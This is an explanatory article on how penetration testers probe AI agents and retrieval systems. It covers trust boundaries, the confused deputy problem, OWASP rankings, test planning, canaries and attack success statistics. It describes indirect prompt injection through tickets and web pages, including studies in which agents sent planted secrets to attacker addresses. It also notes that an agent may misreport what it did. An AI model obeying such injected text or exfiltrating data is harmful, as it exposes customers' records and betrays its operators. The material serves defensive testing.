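# Tool abuse and data extraction in AI agents and retrieval systems: how penetration testers probe trust boundaries

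## How AI agents and retrieval systems work, and where their trust boundaries lie

A language model on its own can only produce text. To make it more useful, companies connect it to other systems, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a store of internal documents. An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can call tools like these and use their results. A retrieval system finds passages in a document collection and gives them to the model along with a question. Many products combine the two. These connections create a security problem, because an outsider who can get text into the model's input, or an employee with few access rights who can ask it questions, may trigger actions or obtain data that the company never meant to allow them.

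Penetration testers look for such paths with the owner's permission. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing*, from the US standards body, describes assessors who work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, produces a widely used ranking of risks for software built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August 2026. Prompt injection, in which text from someone without authority steers the model, ranks first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Disclosure of sensitive information ranks second, and "excessive agency", meaning more tools, rights or autonomy than the job needs, ranks third.

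### What a model receives and returns

A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a continuation, one token at a time. The messages in a chat are separated only by formatting. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a popular software library, explains that a template turns the list of messages into a single token sequence. Marker tokens show where each message begins and whether it belongs to the system's operator, the user or the model. These markers are part of the same sequence as the message text, and the model has learned in training what tends to follow them. All the text the model receives at one moment is its context.

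*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) gives a formal version. The input X contains the user's prompt Q, the external context E and the available tools G. The output Y is either an answer in words or a decision to call a tool. The model, with parameters θ, samples Y from the conditional distribution π_θ(Y | X). The user's request belongs to Q and an email from a stranger belongs to E, but the model receives both as parts of the same X.

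### One turn of the agent loop

Take a fictional company that sells kitchen appliances online. Its support desk staff use an AI agent, the support assistant, which reads customer tickets, searches internal documents, looks up customer records and sends email. The assistant has its own account on the customer database, with access to every customer's record.

A support employee, Dana, receives a ticket about a kettle that arrived broken and asks the assistant to deal with it. The software around the model first assembles the context: the company's standing instructions, Dana's request, the text of the ticket and a description of each tool. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* notes that the service inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, where they take up context like any other text.

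The model then returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as "look up customer record" with a customer number. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The company's application reads the request, runs the query with the assistant's credentials, adds the result to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model. The model may next request a search for the returns policy, and after that an email to the customer. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer without a tool call, or stops for another reason that the application has to handle. OpenAI describes the same cycle for its own models.

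The application resends the earlier messages and results on every pass through this cycle, so a misleading sentence in the ticket is still in the context when the model chooses the email's recipient. Some calls also run outside the company's code. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where several calls may take place before the company's application receives a response. Because the company's code never handles these calls, its checks cannot stop them.

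Other agents reach their tools through connectors, which link them to an outside service, usually with a user's permissions, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tools that separate programs offer. The model still proposes an action, and other software executes it. A company needs a reliable check between those two steps, and can put one there. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the model in classical security terms as an "untrusted code generator" and says that software must validate its output before executing it.

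### How retrieval brings documents in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Bodea, Meisenbacher et al., 2026) divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the documents in the knowledge base, splits them into passages called chunks, and passes each chunk through an embedding model. The model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. A database built for similarity search stores the embeddings. When Dana asks whether the company refunds a kettle after forty days, the retriever embeds the question the same way and picks the k chunks whose embeddings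 are closest to it, where the developer sets k. In the generation stage, software inserts those chunks into the context with a prewritten prompt, and the model writes an answer using them and what it learned in training.

This procedure does not check access rights. The closest match to Dana's question might be the returns policy or a confidential finance department memo about refund fraud. Similarity search ranks both by meaning alone, so unless a developer has added a filter, the memo enters the context and may appear in the answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun liken this to insecure direct object reference, an old fault in web applications in which a server returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier.

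Which fix can work also depends on where the data leaks. A filter on the assistant's answers, for example, would not protect customer data in an unsecured database of embeddings. Bodea and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted the leaks into five types. Four come from data that passes through the system internally, and one comes from what users type into their prompts. The review also found that few papers state explicitly which type of leak they protect against, which makes many claims of protection hard to compare.

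### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

Dana, the customer, the finance department and the assistant's database account all have different rights, and the loop mixes text and requests from all of them. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between components or people with different rights. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* cites the line between the public internet and a private network as an example. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which establishes whether that caller may take the requested action. Data that crosses a boundary may need to be validated or blocked.

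Security engineers knew what happens without such checks long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) on their own files and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

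Every component followed the rules. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files. The operators added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler could write only to that file on the user's behalf.

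A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. The support assistant could become one because it can open every customer's record and processes text from customers who may each see only their own. If a ticket contains text that the model follows as a command, which is indirect prompt injection, the assistant could use its valid credentials to fetch another customer's record. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes a confused deputy as an agent with higher privileges than its user that someone tricks into unauthorised actions.

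The table sets out the assistant's boundaries.

| Boundary | Who supplies the data | Whose rights should apply | What software should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to model | The support employee who types a request | That employee's | The employee's identity and role |
| Outside content to model | Customers, through their tickets | The customer's; a ticket gives no right to direct the assistant | The origin of the text, and which tools stay available while it is in the context |
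| Model to tool | The model, from everything in its context | The employee's, for this ticket only | The tool and every argument, for instance that the customer number belongs to the ticket |
| Tool to service | The application, with the assistant's credentials | The employee's, even if the assistant's account can do more | Permission for each request, in the database or mail service itself |
| Store to reader | The authors of internal documents, through the retriever | Those of the employee who will read the answer | Access to the source document, before a chunk enters the context |
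| System to internet | The assistant, in emails, links and web requests | Those of the recipient, who must have a right to the data | The destination and the content, before anything leaves |

Different attackers start at different rows. An employee who wants the finance memo can ask the assistant questions. Someone who writes a malicious ticket may never have used the assistant, and Dana, who opens the ticket, has no reason to suspect anything.

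The tool-to-service boundary is easy to get wrong because the fault doesn't show in normal use. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a tool that should read the current user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's. It returns the right documents as long as every request is honest. OWASP also describes a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages but is built on a component that can also send them.

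Developers can sometimes take a decision away from the model. OpenAI's guide advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, such as an order number. This advice is meant to make tools work well, but it also has a security benefit. If the application takes the customer number from the ticket's record, the ticket's wording cannot change whose data the lookup returns.

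### Why the model cannot serve as the access check

A developer could skip these checks and instead write the policy into the assistant's instructions, telling it to show a record only to its owner and finance documents only to finance staff. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models enforce a written policy. The study used two public collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave every database four roles with progressively narrower access. The model received a question, the database's layout and the user's permissions, and had to return either a database query or a refusal.

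On Spider, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the requests it should have refused, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 58%. A second model call that compared the proposed query with the policy raised GPT-4o-mini's rate to 86%. On BIRD, about 35% of GPT-4o-mini's refusals were wrong because the user had the necessary rights. Longer and more complex policies made every design less reliable.

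These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would surely score better. There is a more lasting lesson in the answer key, which Klisura and colleagues produced with a deterministic program that compared the tables and columns each question needed with those the role could see. Databases have done this kind of comparison consistently for decades, so asking a model to estimate the result adds errors without any benefit.

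The questions in that experiment were also honest. An attacker can write text to make the model misjudge who is asking, and the architecture offers little protection. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), a model processes all tokens through the same attention mechanism, the operation that lets each token influence the others, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training can teach the model some distinction. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measures the distance between the internal representations of instruction text and user text in Llama 3.1 8B. The distance rose from about 0.61 at the input to about 0.91 at layer 8, then declined steadily up to layer 31, close to where the output forms. The paper concludes that the model separates the two kinds of text for a while but cannot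 sustain the separation. That is plausible, though the two samples probably differed in style as well as origin, and the measurement does not separate the effects of style and origin.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) avoided this difficulty by wrapping identical web text in different role markers and training classifiers on the model's internal states, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The classifiers were then applied to text that read like a user's message but carried the marker for tool output. If markers governed the model's internal representation, the classifiers should have given almost no probability to "user". In three of the models they gave it between 79 and 88%, which shows that style had outweighed the marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate also rose with this role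 confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A customer who writes like an employee can therefore gain some of an employee's influence over the model, whatever marker the ticket carries.

An attacker can also succeed by chance after enough attempts. If each attempt gets past the model with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. A model that makes the right decision 99% of the time would therefore score very well on a benchmark but protect poorly against an attacker who can keep trying. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts, while a company that watches for failed tool calls may catch the attacker early.

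Researchers are trying to build the missing separation into models. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* wraps instructions and data in typed blocks and trains the model to execute only instructions that an explicit call refers to, while *Chain-of-Authorization* trains authorisation into the model itself. Experts disagree about how far this can go. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and leaves open whether training could make such labels effective. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more pessimistic, arguing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that models are "inherently confusable" deputies because they only predict the next token and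 have no underlying distinction between data and instructions. On this view, engineers could repair a program like Hardy's compiler but can't repair a model in the same sense, so designers should limit what a confused model is able to do.

"Inherently" is a strong word for a technology that changes this fast, and a different architecture might prove it wrong. The design decision is the same either way. OWASP recommends putting authorisation in the downstream systems, such as the database and the mail service, and validating every request there. Those checks hold however often the model is fooled.

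### Testing a system and testing a model's refusals

Much published safety testing measures refusals by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it answers. In a penetration test of the support assistant, testers check whether someone can trigger an action or obtain data without having the right to do so. Ye and colleagues ran one experiment of each kind. In the first, six models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests in a benchmark of 313 harmful ones. In the second, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. In 100 attacks, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. A stronger injection raised the rate to between 56 and 70%.

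Users ask agents to upload files every day, so an upload is not a harmful request in the sense of the first experiment. It was an attack only because of where the instruction came from. A good refusal score therefore gives little information about the second result, which also depends on software that a refusal test doesn't cover. If the network had blocked uploads to unknown servers, the same model output would not have sent any data out.

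For this reason, penetration testers examine the whole chain. According to one definition in NIST's glossary, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. In the support assistant, text in a ticket might influence the model's actions, the database account might have access to every record, and the email tool might send to any address. Each fault could seem tolerable when reviewed separately, but together they let a stranger submit a ticket that makes the assistant email them another customer's file.

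## Planning and measuring a penetration test of an AI system

A penetration test of an AI agent follows roughly the same order as a test of other software. The owner gives permission, the testers learn how the system works and attack it within agreed limits, and the owner repairs the faults they find. But with an agent, the model can respond differently to the same input, so a single attempt reveals little about how often an attack works. A successful attack also makes the agent do something real, such as emailing a stranger, so the testers have to make that action harmless beforehand.

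OWASP published a testing method, the GenAI Red Teaming Manual, in 2026. Red teaming broadly means simulating attacks, and it can include tests for biased or harmful answers. The method has eight phases, according to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes them in order. Testers first plan and scope the test. They then gather information about the target (reconnaissance) and chart every point where someone could reach or influence it (surface mapping). Next they carry out the attacks (exploitation), check whether a compromise can outlast one conversation or open up restricted actions, and measure the damage. The seventh phase covers scoring and reporting, and the eighth covers repair.

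### Permission, limits and inventory

The owner's written authorisation should name the systems, accounts and dates the test covers, and a person who can stop it. It should also list any actions the testers must never trigger for real, and set rules for storing transcripts, which may contain personal data. If employees approve some of the agent's actions, testers may want to find out whether urgent wording or a long queue of requests leads them to approve a bad action. The authorisation has to cover that too, because the employees become part of the test.

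A company can give permission to test only the systems it controls. The support assistant from the previous section depends on a model provider, and perhaps on an outside mail service or MCP server. The testers may need separate permission from the owners of those services, or may have to leave them out of the test.

A spending limit is also sensible. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations. An attack that traps the agent in a loop could therefore use up a month's budget.

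The testers then need an inventory. OWASP advises companies to identify every AI system they operate and rate each one by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. For a single agent, OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends listing the tools, data sources, trust boundaries and every place where outside text can enter, including users' messages, retrieved documents and tool results. The testing firm AppSec Labs, in its service description *AI tool and function calling testing*, asks clients for a list of tools, accounts at more than one privilege level and a view of the calls the model actually makes.

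A useful inventory of the support assistant's tools lists what each one can read or change, whose credentials it uses and whether anyone can undo its actions. The inventory can expose a problem before the first attack. Here, the lookup tool reads every customer's record and the email tool accepts any address, so the testers know to try combining them to send customer records to an outside address.

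### Choosing an attacker and a goal

The next decision is which attackers the testers will imitate. The table gives three for the support assistant, each with different access. A defence against one may do nothing against another.

| Attacker | Access the testers receive | Goal | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The public ticket form | Get another customer's record sent outside the company | The test mail server receives an invented secret from that record |
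| Ordinary user | A support employee's account | Read a confidential finance memo | The retriever's log shows that it returned the memo to that account |
| Tool supplier | Control of one connected tool's description and results | Make the assistant use a second tool that the task does not need | The application's log shows the second call and its arguments |

The goal of a penetration test has to be specific enough that two people looking at the same records would agree on whether the attack succeeded. "Submit tickets as customer A until customer B's record reaches an outside address" is specific enough, while "make the assistant misbehave" is too vague. The testers should set the goal before they see any results, because otherwise they may be tempted to count any odd behaviour as a success.

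### Why a list of risks is not a test method

A company might instead ask for a test "against the OWASP Top 10", but OWASP has two relevant lists. The first is the August 2026 ranking for applications built on language models. OWASP's September announcement (2026) confirms excessive agency in third place. It was sixth in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

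This was the first edition to combine practitioners' votes with records of real incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes make up three-quarters of the score and the incidents one quarter. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. This may be right, but the counts would also be low if databases filed successful injections under their consequences, such as a data leak.

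The second list, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, covers agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the entries and links most of them to incidents. The first three are hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. The rest are supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

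Both lists help testers notice risks they might have missed, but an entry such as "tool misuse" doesn't specify who attacks, from which account, how many times or what counts as success. OWASP (2025) describes the agentic list as a "clear starting point". One attack can also fall under several entries. For example, a ticket that makes the support assistant email another customer's record involves prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Testing each entry separately could miss this combination.

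The rankings also describe applications in general. Weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them rank ninth on the 2026 list, according to SC Media, but they might be the greatest risk to a company that sells document search.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is closer to a method. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide contains 32 named tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. The tests for indirect prompt injection, limits on agent behaviour and exfiltration at runtime clearly belong in a penetration test of the support assistant. Those for content bias and explainability measure other qualities, so testers still have to pick the tests that fit their attacker and goal.

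OWASP publishes criteria that help companies hiring outside testers recognise superficial "jailbreak-only" services. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. As the previous section explained, a model's refusals give little information about whether an outsider can make it send out a file.

### An isolated copy, canaries and stand-ins

Testers should attack a separate copy of the system, because a successful test causes real actions, as AppSec Labs points out. OWASP advises giving the copy the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the production system. Permissions need particular care, because the test can miss a serious fault if the copy's database account has fewer rights than the real one, or find a fault that doesn't exist in production if it has more.

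The test copy of the system should use the real model. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends testing without a simulated model, because an agent can pass every unit test and still call the wrong tool or put personal data into a tool's arguments. Testers do replace dangerous tools, such as the email tool, with stand-ins that accept and record the same requests but don't carry them out. A stand-in should return the same response as the real tool, because the model uses that response to choose its next step. An error might cause the model to give up or try another route.

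Some tools run on the model provider's servers, where the company can't replace them. Testers can switch these tools off or restrict them to websites they control, and should state the difference in their report.

The copy should contain invented customers and documents, with canaries among them. A canary is a harmless made-up secret whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. Each location, such as customer B's record, the finance memo or the assistant's instructions, needs its own canary so that the testers can tell where a leak came from.

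Canaries also make automatic scoring more reliable. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with a detection rule. In its example, the attack asks for someone's phone number and the rule looks for any series of digits. That rule would also match an order number, which testers can avoid by planting an invented phone number and searching for only that number.

A search for an exact canary can miss a leak if the model translates, encodes or paraphrases the text. For documents, an invented fact may therefore work better than a random code. For example, if a finance memo mentions a refund limit of £347 that appears nowhere else, the figure will probably survive a paraphrase. Testers should still read a sample of the outputs themselves.

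OWASP recommends adding a canary document to the knowledge base through the real indexing process and confirming that the retriever can find it before testing how the model reacts. Without this check, a test that finds no problem might only mean that the document never reached the model.

### Testing with and without sight of the code

In a black-box test, the testers see only what an attacker would see. They send inputs, observe outputs and infer the rest. For example, they may infer the model family from how the system refuses requests. In a white-box test, they can also read the code, the configuration and the assistant's instructions.

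A black-box test gives a realistic idea of how hard an attack is to discover. However, testers may have two weeks while an attacker has a year, so access to the code partly makes up for the shorter time. A tester who reads the lookup tool's code might see within an hour that it accepts any customer number. Testers still need to run the attack to find out how often a malicious ticket gets the model to exploit that weakness.

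They can also test parts of the system without the model. OWASP recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the layer that controls access. For the support assistant, a tester could use Dana's credentials to request the record of a customer unrelated to the current ticket. If the software returns the record, the access check is missing. One attempt usually proves this, because ordinary access rules give the same answer every time. The test will also expose the problem if the only rule against such requests is in the assistant's written instructions.

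The same approach works for retrieval. Testers can query the document store directly with different users' credentials and compare the results with each user's rights in the original system. OWASP counts retrieving an unauthorised chunk as a failure even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

It is sensible for most companies to give testers the code and logs, because they will find more faults in the time available. Testers should then be required to reproduce each important finding from the attacker's starting point, to show whether an outsider using a ticket form could reach the fault.

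Before any attack, the testers should confirm that the controls work under normal conditions. If the address filter was never switched on, for example, they can't tell from a later leak whether an attacker could get past it. OWASP then recommends testing prompt injection at each entry point, with separate tests for single messages and long conversations, because a model that resists the first message may comply by the tenth. Unless they are testing persistence, the testers should clear the agent's memory between runs so that one attack doesn't influence the next.

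### What counts as proof

A model's description of its own actions is weak evidence of what it did, so a tester who reads only the final message can misjudge the result. The support assistant might report that it emailed a customer's record when it never called the email tool, or it might end with a refusal after an earlier tool call has already sent the record.

Proof of a successful attack should come from the component that carried out the action. For a tool call, this is the application's log of the tool's name, arguments and result. For exfiltration, it is a network record or a message in the mail stand-in that contains the canary. If the model requests a forbidden lookup and the database rejects it, the attack misled the model but the access check held. Testers should report that separately from a leak.

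OWASP recommends checking that the agent can't suppress or alter its logs during an attack. An agent with write access to the log folder could destroy the evidence, even if the attacker didn't intend it.

Popular toolkits don't necessarily collect such evidence. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit, sends adversarial prompts to a model, continues the conversation based on the replies, scores those replies and stores everything. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a report from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, rates it as ready for production use in this work. But PyRIT does not natively observe tool calls, and it doesn't track an agent's internal state or test several cooperating agents together. The report puts PyRIT's support for testing prompts against agents at about 80% and for validating the whole system at about 40%, though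 these figures are best read as rough judgements.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) suggests recording an agent's tool calls separately and comparing them with its replies. In the paper's example, an agent replies that it will disable a firewall. PyRIT can score that reply, but it does not check whether the agent called the firewall's software.

This affects how to interpret the numbers PyRIT users report. The Alliance's test plan counts refusals, compliant replies and ambiguous replies, and calculates an "exploit success rate". Without a record of tool calls, this rate measures only how often the model agreed in words to an attack. BlackIce, a package from the software company Databricks, makes PyRIT and 13 other tools easier to install, but testers still have to connect them to the right logs.

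### How many attempts are enough

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total, and it depends heavily on the goal. Suppose testers submit 200 malicious tickets to the support assistant and get these invented results:

| Event | Tickets | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests another customer's record | 24 | 12% |
| The database returns that record | 24 | 12% |
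| The model requests an email with the canary to an outside address | 10 | 5% |
| The mail stand-in receives the canary | 6 | 3% |

Someone could truthfully report a rate of 12%, 5% or 3% from this test, so two products' rates are comparable only if the testers used the same goal and similar attacks. The table also shows that the database stopped none of the 24 lookups, while a filter on outgoing email stopped four of the ten messages.

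An attacker can usually try more than once. As the previous section explained, k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. According to NeuralTrust, the Red Teaming Manual includes a metric called pass@k, a common name for this kind of probability. By the same formula, testers need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 1% of the time.

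If all n attempts fail, the true success rate p might still be above zero. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of n failures in a row would be below 5%.

The next table applies the bound to an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

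| Test attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | Attacker's chance over 100 attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

A test with 100 failed attempts and no successes is compatible with a 95% chance of success for an attacker who also makes 100 attempts. That figure is the worst case within the bound, and the true rate could be far lower. Few companies will pay for 6,000 attempts at every goal, and a direct test of the database's access check gives a firmer answer for much less money.

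These calculations assume independent attempts. If one of 100 attack texts always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, and the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chance is 1% for an attacker who picks one text at random and repeats it 100 times, and 100% for an attacker who tries each text once.

The same problem affects the upper bound. Suppose testers use ten attack texts ten times each, and all 100 attempts fail. If repeats of a text always have the same result, the testers have only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per text and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ at 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. But testers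 can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, so cautious testers also report the number of distinct texts, though even these may be close variations of a single idea.

Another weakness of testing with a fixed set of attacks is that real attackers aren't limited to it. The 3/n bound applies to attempts like the ones in the test, and someone who studies the failed attempts can write something quite different. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, testing only the ordinary injections would not have shown how often the stronger one succeeded. Developers can also train or filter against a published set until the score improves, while doing little to stop new attacks.

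OWASP therefore recommends assuming that attackers know the test inputs, and adding variations in wording, format and encoding. Automatic variations help, but a skilled tester who studies each failed attempt before designing the next better imitates a real attacker. If the model's weights are public, an attacker may also practise on a separate copy. Those attempts never appear in the company's logs, and a limit on tickets per customer would not slow them down.

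### Rating severity

Severity depends on the likelihood of an attack and on what the agent can reach if the attack succeeds. At the 3% rate from the invented test, an attacker who submits 50 independent tickets has a 78% chance of obtaining at least one record. If the company has 200,000 customers, the attacker can target any of them. The table compares this finding with other possible ones.

| Finding | Likelihood | What the agent can reach | Severity |
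|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket makes the assistant email another customer's record | 3% per ticket, and anyone can submit one | Any of 200,000 records, in an email that nobody can recall | Critical |
| The same attack after the database limits lookups to the ticket's own customer | The model still requests the wrong record 12% of the time | Only the attacker's own record | Low |
| An employee finds the finance memo by asking about refunds | Nearly every attempt, but only from a staff account | One confidential memo, which stays inside the company | High |
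| A ticket makes the assistant describe its tools | Most attempts | No customer data, though the description may help with another attack | Low |

The first two rows involve the same model and ticket. The repair left the model just as easy to mislead but removed its access to other customers' data. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that limiting an agent to one record means "you've turned a breach into a log entry".

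OWASP lists other factors that should raise an agent's rating, including more freedom to act without approval and effects that persist across sessions, can spread to other agents or can't be reversed. An alert can lower the rating if staff can respond in time. They might manage that when an attack needs hundreds of tickets, but an alert would do little against one that sends the record on the first attempt.

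OWASP also warns against dismissing a rare but serious outcome because testers seldom observed it. Even after 300 failed attempts, a success rate of up to 1% remains plausible. That may be acceptable for a misleading answer about kettles, but not if one success could delete the customer database.

### The report and the retest

For each finding, the report should give the attacker's starting access and goal, the steps to reproduce the attack, and the log entries that prove it. It should also state the model version and the number of distinct attack texts, attempts and successes. OWASP asks for observed rates instead of a single pass or fail, and treats untested areas as findings. For example, if the testers never tried attacks through ticket attachments, the report should state that.

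The manual's last phase pairs each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it and adds successful attacks to the automated tests that developers run after every change. After the owner repairs the faults, the testers try again.

A retest can easily be too small to show whether a repair worked. If an attack works 3% of the time and the repair has no effect, there is a 54% chance that 20 new attempts will all fail. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. The retest should include new attack texts as well as the old ones, because developers may have blocked a particular phrase without fixing the underlying fault. If the repair is an access rule in the database, testers should check that rule directly.

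They also need to submit ordinary tickets, because an assistant that refuses every lookup would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to Dana. OWASP recommends measuring how often security controls block legitimate work, and repeating the tests regularly, at least before each deployment. A new model version can change how often an attack succeeds even if the company's own code hasn't changed.

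## How text from outside becomes an instruction

In the invented test of the support assistant, 24 of 200 malicious tickets made the model request another customer's record. The attackers needed only the public ticket form. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that the model will read while working for someone else.

Early research looked at the direct version, in which the attacker is the user. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described how typed text could replace a model's assigned goal or make it reveal its instructions. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect version in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). A user who tricks an assistant gains extra access only if the assistant has more rights than the user, but an outsider who tricks it through a ticket starts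 with no rights, so even an assistant limited to Dana's own permissions is worth attacking.

### The steps of an attack

The attacker first needs somewhere to put text that the system will read. Anyone can submit a ticket or send an email, and any employee may be able to edit an internal wiki. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and adversaries among those who can embed instructions in a web page. A company might trust a supplier's website but have no reason to trust the customer reviews on it, so testers need to know who can write to each part of a source. The description of a connected tool is also outside text if another company wrote it.

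The agent then has to read the text. It may do so when Dana opens the ticket, when a search returns the page, or automatically when a message arrives. Software usually converts the page or file into plain text first, and the result can include text that a browser doesn't display, so Dana could look at the same page as the assistant and see nothing odd. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

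Next, the model has to treat the text as an instruction. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in documents and tool results, but they can't train a model to ignore them all, because many are legitimate. If Dana asks the assistant to handle a return according to the returns policy, and the policy requires a photograph, the assistant should request one. The model has to judge whether the person it works for would want it to follow an instruction, and often has only the text to go on. As Ye and colleagues found, text that reads like a user's message can outweigh the marker that labels it as tool output.

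Finally, the model requests a tool call and software carries it out. A defender can stop the attack at any of these steps. The company can restrict who writes to a source, or keep outside text away from an agent that holds confidential data. A detector can look for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and training can make the model less likely to obey them. Software can also refuse the tool call. Restrictions on writing and on tool calls work even if nobody recognises the attack, whereas training and detectors depend on recognising it. Most published attack rates measure how often training and detectors fail.

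### Why routine wording succeeds where hostile wording fails

Rahman and Kim tested how much this recognition depends on wording. Their agent had to summarise a web page. Its context also contained a secret planted as a canary and a policy that allowed the agent to send the secret to only one trusted server. The attacker controlled only the text of the page. The agent made one decision, either to finish with a reply or to send data to an address. The sending tool was a mock that only recorded its arguments.

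Each trial used a clean and a poisoned version of the page. An attack succeeded only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean version and leaked it after reading the poisoned one. This excludes cases in which the agent would have leaked the secret anyway. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and one small open model each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral series.

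The first set of attacks had ten types, most of them openly hostile or suspicious. They included direct commands, claims that a newer policy applied, urgent requests from a supposed IT department, and encoded text. GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 trials, GPT-4o mini in 10%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%.

The pages in the second set used routine language to get the same leak. They presented the secret as an ordinary technical part of the task, or made the attacker's address look like the trusted server's. GPT-4o now leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials, or 40%, and its rate on individual pages ranged from 0 to 100%. Five of the six models leaked the secret far more often than on the first set. The sixth, Mistral, had already leaked it in 26% of trials on the first set, and its rate barely changed.

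GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other five models are no stronger, so the 100% figure is not an estimate for current agents. The comparison between the two sets is more informative, because GPT-4o ignored a request that looked like a leak but often carried out the same leak when it looked like routine work.

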